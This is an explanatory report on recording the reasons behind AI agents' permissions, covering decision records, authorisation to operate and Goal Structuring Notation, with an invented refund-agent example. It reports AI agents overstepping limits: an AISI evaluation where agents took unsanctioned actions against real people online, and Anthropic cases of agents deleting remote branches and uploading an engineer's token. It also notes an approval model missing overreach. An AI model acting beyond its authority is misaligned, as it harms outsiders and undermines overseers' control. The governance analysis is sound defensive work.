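# Documenting Why AI Agents Are Given Permissions: Decision Records and Safety Arguments

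## AI agents, their permissions and the missing reasons

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools, not only by producing text. For example, a chatbot can draft an email about a late parcel, while an agent can also send the email, look up the order and refund the customer. Organisations now let agents send messages, move money, change program code and alter access rights. Somebody has to give the agent permission for each of these actions and presumably thinks it safe enough, but often nobody records the reasons.

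Two kinds of document could hold the missing reasons. A decision record is a short, dated note of what someone decided and why. A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that something is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have long relied on such arguments. It is an open question whether either can let others inspect and challenge the reasons behind an agent's permissions.

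### How an agent gets its permissions

The language model in an AI agent cannot act on the outside world by itself. The software around it supplies a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request to use one of them, and the software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the tool call as the point where control has to apply, because that is where a plan starts to affect the outside world.

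A permission is a technical setting that lets an agent perform a type of action on a resource. A firm can grant permissions by opening an account for the agent, as it would for a new employee, or by issuing an access token, a piece of data that the agent's software presents to a service as proof that someone has allowed certain operations. The tool list also limits the agent, which can call only the tools that the surrounding software offers. An approval prompt stops the agent before a step so that a person can allow or deny it.

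Real products mix these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how permissions work in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. Users can add rules that always allow particular commands, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. They can also turn off the approval prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations, or use a newer mode in which a second model judges the riskier actions in the user's place.

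AI agents already have broad access. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), branded by the security vendor Netskope, found that agents could write to collaboration tools in 53% of organisations, to email in 40% and to code repositories in 25%. In 8%, they could write to identity providers, which control who can log in to other systems.

Under the standard rule of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that this rule is hard to apply to agents because the user states a goal and the agent works out the steps as it goes. Nobody fully knows what the job requires when the permissions are granted. In the paper's example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both plans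 produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party and so needs a permission that the first does not.

Firms also seem to assume least privilege more often than they check it. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey that Enterprise Management Associates ran for the vendor Cequence. Of the 202 IT and security leaders surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this.

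### Capability, permission, authority and rationale

This section and later ones use the example of an invented retailer. Its AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and may issue refunds of up to £200 without human approval. The agent made no improper refunds in 3,000 test cases. The retailer tolerates £2,500 a month in improper refunds, or about twelve refunds of the full £200.

The agent's *capability* is what it is able to do. The model behind it can compose a request for a £5,000 refund as easily as one for £50, and it could write to a customer promising free delivery for life. These abilities came with the model and were not chosen by anyone at the retailer.

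The agent's *permissions* are the actions the retailer's systems allow it to take. Suppose the payment service cannot cap refunds by amount, so the agent's token works for any sum. The £5,000 refund would then succeed.

An agent's *authority* is what it is entitled to do on someone's behalf, which may be less than its permissions allow. In this example, the agent's authority stops at £200. The *principal* is the person or organisation that grants the agent its authority and on whose behalf it acts, in this case the retailer. A *grant* is the act of giving authority, or the record of that act.

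The *rationale* is the set of reasons why someone judged the grant acceptable at the time. The retailer's rationale presumably included the 3,000 tests, the £2,500 tolerance and a belief that real customers behave like the ones in the tests.

People confuse an agent's role, ability, permission and authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a job description in an agent's instructions does not set a boundary, though operators sometimes treat it as one. A general-purpose model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a stock-market order, but neither its role nor its ability determines whether it is allowed to place one. Permission also differs from authority, since an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

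Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents exceeded what users had authorised. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents already had the access they needed. Outsiders can exploit such access by tricking a program into misusing its valid credentials. Such a program is known in security as a *confused deputy*, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives this danger as a reason for strict control over the permissions agents receive.

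Technical research on agent permissions deals mostly with the first three notions. Zhou and Zhang sort recent work into four families: writing policies, tying them to identities, checking actions, and controlling where information flows. All four help to state a limit or enforce it. A perfect system of this kind would hold the refund agent to £200 every time, but it would not show why the limit was £200 rather than £50. Least privilege does not determine the figure either, because an agent that handles refunds needs some power to refund, and how much is safe depends on facts about the agent, the customers and the firm's finances.

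### An old judgement and newer models

A rationale was central to an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the evaluation down within about an hour. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

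AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents therefore had the capability and the permission but not the authority, although AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary.

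In explaining the fourth element, AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The permission stayed in place after the reason for it no longer held. AISI now says that evaluators must actively justify internet access, which was previously the default.

This case supports only limited conclusions. The configuration was unusual, some of the task prompts contained mistakes that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A written rationale would not have blocked any of the 19 actions. It could have named the models for which the judgement held, which would have given someone a clear reason to revisit that judgement when Mythos 5 arrived, though they might not have done so.

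### How many agents act without sign-off

Surveys give very different pictures of ordinary firms, partly because they ask different questions. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions that a year earlier they would have wanted a person to approve, and that 49% can fully see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter (26%) are comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised. Confidence was much higher on a looser question in the same survey, where 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems reach their data, according to *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). Illumio sells software that restricts what systems can reach, so these findings suit its business.

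ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI actions before execution, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation. Of the respondents, 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators.

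Other surveys suggest more caution. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey that the vendor Token Security commissioned, found fully autonomous models in only 13% of organisations. A further 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and keep human review for the rest. Some firms may also be reducing agents' autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents allow some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, down from 75% in the previous month's survey. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

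The closest figure to a measure of how many organisations record their reasons also comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 59% report clear documentation of what their agents are for. It also found that 68% conduct permission reviews. Both figures are better than the vendors' warnings suggest. However, a statement of purpose such as "this agent handles refunds" does not explain why £200 is an acceptable limit, and a reviewer who knows only the purpose can check little more than whether the agent still uses its permissions.

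Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, gives Zorz a plausible explanation of how the reasons go missing. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has just become useful. Firms therefore put off setting limits until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes." If he is right, many permissions start out provisional and become permanent without anyone deciding that they should.

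### Why a click on "approve" records no reason

Approval prompts put a human decision before each action, but they become a less reliable safeguard as their number grows. People who face many requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

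Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the true numbers are probably worse.

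Unlike usage figures, experiments can show how often people approve requests they should refuse, because the experimenter knows which requests those are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the ones outside the task. Another group wrote standing rules in advance and could have used them to allow or block actions without being asked. They mostly chose "ask me" instead, and then said yes when asked. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that ran in this group, 133 had explicit human approval. A log records what happened but not why it was allowed, so all 133 would look properly authorised in it.

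Part of the problem is that a prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an external auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is fine and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file. In the paper's study of 80 volunteers, people with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. People who saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and the full history still approved 32.5%. The added information seems to help, but it raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds.

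When a person approves an agent's action, the log records who approved which action and when, but not why. The entry is the same whether the person opened the file and checked it, trusted the agent because it had behaved well all week, or only wanted to dismiss the prompt. The log also does not record how far the person meant the consent to extend. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

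Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it built a model to approve actions in place of a human. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier. The sample is small, but this is the error one would expect if approvals do not include their scope and reasons.

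Adding a "reason" box to every prompt would probably not fix this, since someone answering their fortieth prompt of the day will type "ok". Asking for reasons when a grant is made is more promising. The retailer sets the £200 limit once, and 10,000 requests a month then run under it, so an afternoon spent writing down the reasons is little work for the number of requests it covers.

### The case for writing the reasons down

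The argument for written rationales has five premises.

1. **Grants rest on reasons.** Someone at the retailer believed something about the agent that made £200 seem acceptable. If the figure was simply the software's default setting, there is no rationale to record, and a document written afterwards would be an invention.
2. **People can write those reasons as claims with evidence.** "Improper refunds will stay below £2,500 a month" is a claim, and the 3,000 test cases are offered as evidence for it. A manager's general sense that the agent is reliable is harder to put in this form.
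3. **Reviewers can find defects in what is written.** A colleague who reads the rationale might ask whether any of the test cases involved a customer who was lying.
4. **A defect, once found, can change the grant.** Somebody must have the power to lower the limit, and must have to answer the objection.
5. **The document stays true of the running system.** If the retailer switches to a new model in March, the tests from January describe a different agent.

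If all five premises hold, a person who took no part in the decision can find out why the agent has its authority, and can get that authority reduced if the reasons turn out to be poor. The argument needs all five. A well-evidenced rationale protects nobody if no one can act on it, and one that describes an earlier version of the agent may be worse than none, because people will rely on it. Nandakumara's account of limits that firms never get round to setting gives some reason to doubt the first premise, and AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt the fifth. The following sections test each premise.

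## Decision records: what was allowed, by whom and why

A decision record states a decision, the reasons for it, the circumstances, the options rejected and the expected consequences. Software teams have kept such records for about fifteen years, and researchers had tried more elaborate versions for decades before that. The case for written rationales assumes that people grant permissions for reasons and can write those reasons down. Experience with decision records supports these assumptions only in part. People readily record what they chose and what they hoped to gain, but they often leave out what they rejected and how sure they were.

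### From design rationale to the one-page record

Design rationale is the reasoning behind a designer's choices. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) credits the design theorist Horst Rittel with the first call to document it systematically, in 1972. Rittel held that no objective test can settle a design question, so someone has to make a judgement that is partly political. In his method, designers build a network of issues, each with the answers they selected and rejected and the arguments for and against them. Permission limits raise the same kind of question. No test of the refund agent can show that £200 is the right limit, because that also depends on how the retailer weighs its losses against its customers' time.

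A simpler notation called questions, options and criteria (QOC) followed around 1990. For the refund agent, the question might be how much it may refund on its own, with options of £50, £200 and no limit, and criteria of low losses and quick service. Lines on a diagram show which options help or harm which criteria.

QOC is easy to explain but seems hard to keep using. In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), Sutcliffe and Ryan taught it to about twelve software designers at one company and gave them fifteen minutes to rough out a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of the discussion on the notation itself, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Eight months later, none of the seven who replied to a follow-up had used QOC again, and none expected to. The notation may not be the only reason, since five cited a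 lack of opportunity and their managers had not pushed them to use it.

Michael Nygard proposed something much lighter in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on a software company's website. His *architecture decision record* covers one significant choice about how a software system is built, takes up a page or two, and has five fields:

- **Title:** a number and a short name.
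- **Context:** the facts and competing pressures, in neutral language.
- **Decision:** what the team will do, in sentences that begin "We will".
- **Status:** proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded.
- **Consequences:** everything the team expects to follow, including the bad effects.

A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard wanted to help newcomers, who can only accept or reverse an old decision blindly if they don't know the reasons for it. The retailer's staff will be in the newcomers' position when someone asks them to raise the refund limit to £300.

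The template has no separate field for reasons, so readers have to work them out from the context and the decision. It also has no field for rejected options, which practitioners seem to want. In *Architecture Decision Records in Practice*, Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues (2024) introduced the records to two teams at a Swedish engineering firm, and the teams asked for a "considered options" section. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests using short decision records outside software design too.

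### A signature that accepts the risk

Nygard's template also has no field for the person accountable for the decision. US government computer security gives that person a central role. Federal systems need an *authorisation to operate*, and the US standards agency NIST sets out the current process in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

The government defines authorisation as a management decision by a senior official to authorise a system and explicitly accept the risk to the organisation, to individuals and to the nation, according to the text reproduced in *Security Authorization* by the security vendor Tenable. An earlier NIST draft of the framework made this acceptance the last step before a system goes into operation, whatever the order of the other tasks. The official first reviews a package of documents. Requirements from the Aerospace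 Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems, then hold the official "accountable for the decision to accept the risks". The package includes a security assessment report, which NIST's draft requires staff to update whenever the system's security controls change.

Authorisation therefore supplies a named person with the power to refuse and an open admission that some risk remains, both of which the architecture decision record lacks. However, readers cannot tell from the signature whether the official had good reasons for signing. Any reasons would be in the package. A record for an AI agent needs both the signature and the reasons, preferably on the same page.

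### Whether teams write, read and maintain them

*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) compared the reasons software designers use with the reasons they write down. It analysed 81 responses, gathered in or before 2005, from practitioners with an average of 17 years in the industry. While 85.2% of respondents often relied on their certainty that a design would work, only 46.9% often documented it. More respondents often documented a design's benefits (69.1%) than its weaknesses (35.8%), and just over a third seldom or never recorded the options they had discarded. When asked why they did not document reasons, 60.5% cited a lack of time or budget, while only 9.9% thought it was not useful.

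The survey is old and self-reported, but a recent study of actual documents found a similar pattern. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) searched the documents connected with a sample of code changes for the reasons behind them. Developers had recorded the goal of nearly every change and the need for about half of them. Each of the other elements, including alternatives and validation (whether anyone had checked that the change worked), was present for at most nine changes and missing for at least 54. These gaps matter more for an agent's permissions than for ordinary code, because a reviewer most needs to see the weaknesses and the checks.

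If time is the main obstacle, shorter forms should help. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) had 33 software engineering students try Nygard's template and a more structured one called MADR. Nygard's scored higher on a combined measure of comprehension, usability and willingness to recommend it. This is weak evidence about experienced staff, but it is consistent with the designers' complaints about QOC.

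Even the short form is not widely used. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that few projects on GitHub used decision records, although the number was growing each year. About half of the projects that used them had between one and five records, which suggests that many teams tried the idea and dropped it.

Some teams may also write the record only after the discussion ends. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, studied 5,800 records from 921 GitHub projects and found that about 63% had the status "accepted" or an equivalent from the start. They conclude that these records bypassed the deliberation the format is supposed to capture. That may be too harsh, because a team can argue in a meeting and write up the result faithfully. But a reader cannot tell such a record from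 one written to justify a choice already made.

There is less evidence on whether the records help their readers. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) reports a controlled experiment in which people revised design decisions after the requirements changed. Individuals and teams who had documentation of the original goals and alternatives decided more effectively, but no more efficiently. In a 1996 study that Sutcliffe and Ryan describe, rationale documents answered 41% of the questions designers asked when reusing an earlier mechanical design. Many of the unanswered questions were about how the design worked, which a rationale is not meant to cover. Ahmeti and colleagues saw better cooperation between their two Swedish teams over three months, though decisions that affected several teams' components remained hard to document. These are modest results for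 such a long research tradition. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of the field after more than thirty years, noted that many of the field's projects, if not most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

Teams maintain decision records unevenly. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) collected 1,060 records from 36 projects, and 283 had no status that the researchers' software could read. The study also looked for *premises*, which are earlier decisions whose reversal would force a team to review a later one. In a sample of 60 records, two AI models acting as annotators agreed on how to classify 58 premises, and the records that depended on these premises failed to mention 16 of them. A human checked 32 of the classifications and agreed with 30. The refund limit could easily have an unmentioned premise. If it depends on an earlier decision to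 let the agent see each customer's refund history, and the privacy team later removes that access, nobody may think to review the limit.

However, the damage in the sample was small. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three records still in force after a decision they depended on had been replaced, though they searched for unmentioned dependencies in only 30 of 66 replacements. AI may also help with this problem. Of the 11 premises that shared the fewest words with the later record, one freely available model found about eight on average, while simple word matching found none.

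### Three formats for agents

In 2026, several authors proposed records specifically for AI agents. The proposals differ in whether they treat a standing grant or a single action as the decision.

The *Security Autonomy Matrix* records standing grants. It is a table for security teams with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. After the name of the workflow come five columns:

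- **Autonomy:** a level from 0 (a person does everything) to 4 (the agent acts alone and a person audits afterwards), set separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting.
- **Accountable person:** who answers for the agent's actions.
- **Gate:** where a person can approve, override or undo an action.
- **Residual risk and safeguard:** the harm that can still happen, and what limits it.
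- **Re-evaluation trigger and expiration:** the events that reopen the decision, and the date when it lapses.

The refund agent would have level 3 for spending, which means it acts alone within set limits. The autonomy, person and gate columns record the decision. The residual-risk column comes closest to giving a reason, since it shows what risk the accountable person knowingly accepted. The trigger column shows what evidence would change that person's mind. No column holds the evidence for the original grant or the case against a lower level. Leaders following the method are supposed to weigh how much damage a wrong action could do and how quickly someone could undo it, but they record only the outcome in the table. The method also has a strict and useful expiry rule. When a row lapses, an agent above level 2 needs a person's approval for every action until the accountable person renews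 the row.

A format for single actions comes from Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In this design, one component judges each action an agent proposes, and four others enforce the judgement on networks, identities, devices and data. Every judgement produces an *evidence record* with six fields:

- the full chain of people and agents through which authority passed
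- the decision
- the policy clauses behind it
- a report from each enforcing component on whether it carried the decision out
- identifiers that link the record to related ones
- a cryptographic seal that exposes later alterations

Tallam intends the policy clauses to show why the system made a decision. For a £140 refund, the clause would be that refunds of up to £200 need no approval. An auditor can learn from this why the refund went through, and re-running the same inputs against the same clauses should reproduce the decision. But none of the six fields contains the reason for setting the limit at £200.

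*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a structured record, called a *Justification Proof*, that must exist before an agent can take a high-stakes action. It is not a mathematical proof. Its five fields are the proposed change, a snapshot of the relevant circumstances, the policies that apply, an assessment of the risk, and the most authority that approval could grant. Several independent evaluators, mostly programs but sometimes people, review the record and approve it, reject it or abstain. If enough approve, the agent receives a temporary credential for that action alone.

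Two of these fields can hold real reasons. When an agent proposes to shut down a server, the snapshot includes the server's current traffic and the systems that depend on it, and the risk assessment covers both. A reviewer can check these facts, which makes them more useful than an agent's remark that the server "appears unused". The system also preserves the evaluators' objections, even when the majority overrules them, while neither Nygard's template nor the Matrix has a place for dissent. The policy field, however, again only cites rules. He and Yu say that their design does not ensure that the policies are correct. They tested whether it enforces its rules, not whether the rules are wise, using 10,000 simulated requests, 2,400 of them unsafe or adversarial.

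Both formats for single actions thus take the standing rule as given and do not record the reasons for it, such as why the refund limit is £200. A simple remedy would be to put a decision record number beside each policy clause, so that an auditor reading the £200 clause can look up who set the limit and why.

### Logs, policies and explanations

Suppose the agent refunds £180 for a coat with a torn sleeve. Four kinds of text might be relevant to this refund, and people easily confuse them.

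The log has the time, the order number and the amount. Even a complete log would show only that the refund happened and which checks it passed.

The policy is the rule that staff and software must follow now. Here, the rule is that refunds of up to £200 need no approval. A policy can stay the same for years, even after all the reasons for it have stopped applying.

The agent might explain the refund by saying that the customer's photograph showed a tear. In the Justification Proof, He and Yu deliberately leave out such explanations because they can be persuasive but impossible to verify. A language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not that account matches the actual cause. Even an accurate explanation would answer a different question, namely why this customer got a refund.

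The decision record documents a choice people at the retailer made before the customer wrote in. It is the only one of the four from which a new manager could learn why the agent was allowed to pay £180 without asking anyone.

### A record for the refund agent

The following record combines Nygard's fields with three additions. It lists the rejected options (from design rationale), names the person who accepts the risk (from government authorisation) and includes an expiry rule (from the Matrix). The retailer and the details of the record are invented.

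| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and date | Record 12: refund limit for the customer-service agent. 20 January 2026. |
| Status | Accepted. |
| Owner | The head of customer operations, who accepts the remaining risk on the retailer's behalf. |
| Context | The agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. We tolerate £2,500 a month in improper refunds. The payment service cannot cap refunds by amount. |
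| Decision | We will let the agent issue refunds of up to £200 without human approval. Software in front of the payment service will hold larger refunds for staff. |
| Reasons | The agent made no improper refund in 3,000 test cases. We consider these tests adequate to show that losses will stay within the tolerance. Most customers will get their money without waiting for staff. |
| Rejected: a £50 limit | Staff would have to approve every refund between £50 and £200, and we expect that they would soon stop reading the requests closely. |
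| Rejected: no limit | A single improper refund of £5,000 would be twice what we tolerate in a month. |
| Expected consequences | Quicker refunds and less routine work. Some improper refunds will go through. Dishonest customers may learn what the agent accepts. |
| Expiry | 20 July 2026. If the owner has not renewed the grant by then, staff will approve every refund. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Staff will approve every refund if the finance team finds more than £2,500 of improper refunds in any month, or if we change the agent's model, instructions or tools. |

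A new employee could read this in two minutes and learn whom to ask, what the retailer feared and when the permission lapses. Anyone who proposes a £300 limit can see which considerations they have to address. If the retailer switches models in March, staff can find out what to do from the last row, but someone has to remember to check it.

The record does not justify the word "adequate". If every improper refund were for the full £200, one in every 800 requests would use up the tolerance. The record does not show whether 3,000 clean tests are enough to rule out that error rate, who wrote the test cases, or how closely they resemble real requests. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the head of customer operations analysed the evidence carefully or only glanced at the pass rate.

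Tang and colleagues found this gap among software designers, who relied on their certainty far more often than they documented it. Adding a field headed "Why the tests are adequate" would not close the gap if the owner could fill it in with another assertion. The owner would have to write a safety argument, a chain of reasoning that sets out the steps from 3,000 test cases to the claim of a monthly loss below £2,500, so that a colleague could accept one step and dispute the next.

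## Safety arguments and how to draw them

A safety case is a safety argument together with its evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the ministry's standard definition, which requires "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that is convincing, understandable and sound. The argument must establish safety "for a given application in a given environment", so it does not extend to other uses or settings. An argument that the retailer's agent can safely refund shoppers on the website would not cover the same agent refunding wholesale buyers, who place larger orders. Engineers use the broader term *assurance case* when the claim may concern security or some other critical property.

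The retailer's decision record uses the word "adequate" without giving the reasoning behind it. Safety engineers have developed ways to write out this kind of reasoning so that other people can check it.

### From nuclear plants to structured arguments

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces safety cases to British nuclear power, where engineers wrote them for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and a 1965 law made them compulsory. The idea gained support after a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore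 accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the fall came from safety cases, because a disaster of that size changes much else about how an industry works.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it, and they became hard to follow as designs grew more complex. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied on computers for safety-critical functions such as shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the old kind of safety case, so they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. Prose arguments were also hard to review. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the argument. Partly for this reason, engineers started to draw arguments as diagrams.

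The main alternative to a safety case is a list of required checks. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit argument that meeting them is enough. Rushby accepts that the guidelines have a very good record. However, a list based on experience is reliable only while new systems resemble old ones. AI agents that move money have almost no history, so a firm that gives authority to such an agent has to supply the reasoning itself.

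### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for arguments, in the early 1990s. Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers, now maintain it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the following elements. The examples are for the refund agent.

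| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a sentence that is true or false | The agent cannot change its own limit. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argue from the size and number of losses. |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence | Test report, section 4 |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition or fact that readers need | "Improper" means that the customer was not entitled to the refund. |
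| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it | The agent receives at most 10,000 requests a month. |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Losses depend only on size and number. |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle above a hollow diamond | A claim that the author has deliberately left without support | The finance team will notice excessive losses. |

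A strategy helps readers follow a step in the argument, like the note "divide both sides by *y*" between two lines of algebra. Deleting every strategy would not change the logic.

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. *SupportedBy*, with a solid arrowhead, points from a goal down to other goals or to evidence. If an author draws two goals beneath a third, they are asserting that the truth of both is enough to establish the one above. *InContextOf*, with a hollow arrowhead, points sideways to a context, assumption or justification. Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath that point, while a justification applies only to the element beside it. Arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

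Two common mistakes in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams hide weak points from reviewers. Some authors put evidence in a context box, where readers take it for background. Others write a claim into a strategy, where no evidence can support it. A diagram without these mistakes may still contain a bad argument. The GSN working group stresses that the notation documents an author's claims but does not establish that they are true.

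### Kelly's six steps

Tim Kelly, a researcher at York, devised a method for building these diagrams from the top down. The working group illustrates it with a hypothetical factory press.

1. **State the goal.** The press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant.
2. **Define its terms.** The author links the goal to documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" needs no definition yet, because the argument will supply one.
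3. **Choose a strategy.** One option is to address every hazard that the engineers have identified.
4. **Give the basis for the strategy.** Here the author needs the list of hazards, and perhaps a reason for thinking it complete.
5. **Turn the strategy into new goals.** Each hazard gets its own claim, for example that the press adequately protects operators from trapping their hands in the drive machinery. The author then repeats the steps for each new goal.
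6. **Cite the evidence.** Once a claim is simple enough, such as one about the safety cage around the drive belts, the author can point to an inspection report.

The intermediate claims are easy to skip. An author who goes straight from "the press is safe" to "the belts have a cage" leaves readers to guess which hazard the cage addresses and whether other hazards exist. The working group calls these gaps "leaps of faith".

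Sometimes the evidence does not support the lowest claim in the argument. If the author can't find better evidence, they have to weaken that claim to what the evidence shows, then revisit every claim above it. The top claim may end up weaker too, which is uncomfortable when a launch date depends on the original version.

Unlike Kelly's author, most firms with AI agents will have run their tests before anyone thought of writing an argument. The working group has a bottom-up method for such cases. The author starts from each piece of evidence, writes down exactly what it shows, and builds upwards until the claims meet the goal. The group recommends this only for people experienced in GSN and warns against forcing evidence to fit claims it does not directly address. The temptation to do so is probably strong when the agent is already running and the author knows what conclusion the firm wants.

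### Modules, patterns and recorded challenges

Version 3 of the standard, from 2021, expanded the rules for splitting and reusing arguments and introduced a way to record objections.

A large argument can consist of *modules*. Each module has an interface, which lists the claims other modules can use, the claims that need support from outside the module, and the context of both. A *contract* between two modules states how a claim in one supports a claim in the other. The company that supplies the retailer's model could argue in its own module that the model resists manipulation, and the retailer could cite that claim. The supplier may publish only the interface to protect its trade secrets, so the retailer would see the claim without the argument for it.

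The retailer would also have to compare contexts. If the supplier tested the model on typed messages and the retailer's customers also send photographs, the supplier's claim does not cover the retailer's use. Rushby complained that nothing in an earlier version ensured that both sides understood a shared claim in the same way. The interfaces in version 3 help by showing both sides the relevant context, but someone still has to read it.

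A *pattern* is a reusable argument with blanks. Its author should explain when it applies and what work remains after someone fills in the blanks. A *template*, in GSN's sense, is a complete argument with a table of values to insert. A firm with 40 similar agents could write one argument and a table with 40 rows. This would save a lot of drawing, but people may fill in the later rows less carefully.

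GSN's new notation for objections is the most relevant addition for anyone who wants to challenge a grant. A reviewer can draw a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or a piece of counter-evidence to any element or link in the argument. If the objection succeeds, a cross marks the part it defeats. The author can challenge the objection in turn. People then judge how much of the argument still holds, since a claim with three supports may survive the loss of one. Unresolved objections can stay in the finished diagram as doubts that the owner has accepted. He and Yu's system for agents also keeps objections, but GSN ties each one to the exact step in dispute.

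The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), connect this addition with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft. Version 3 also lets authors mark any link that has its own confidence argument, a separate argument for believing that step.

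### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

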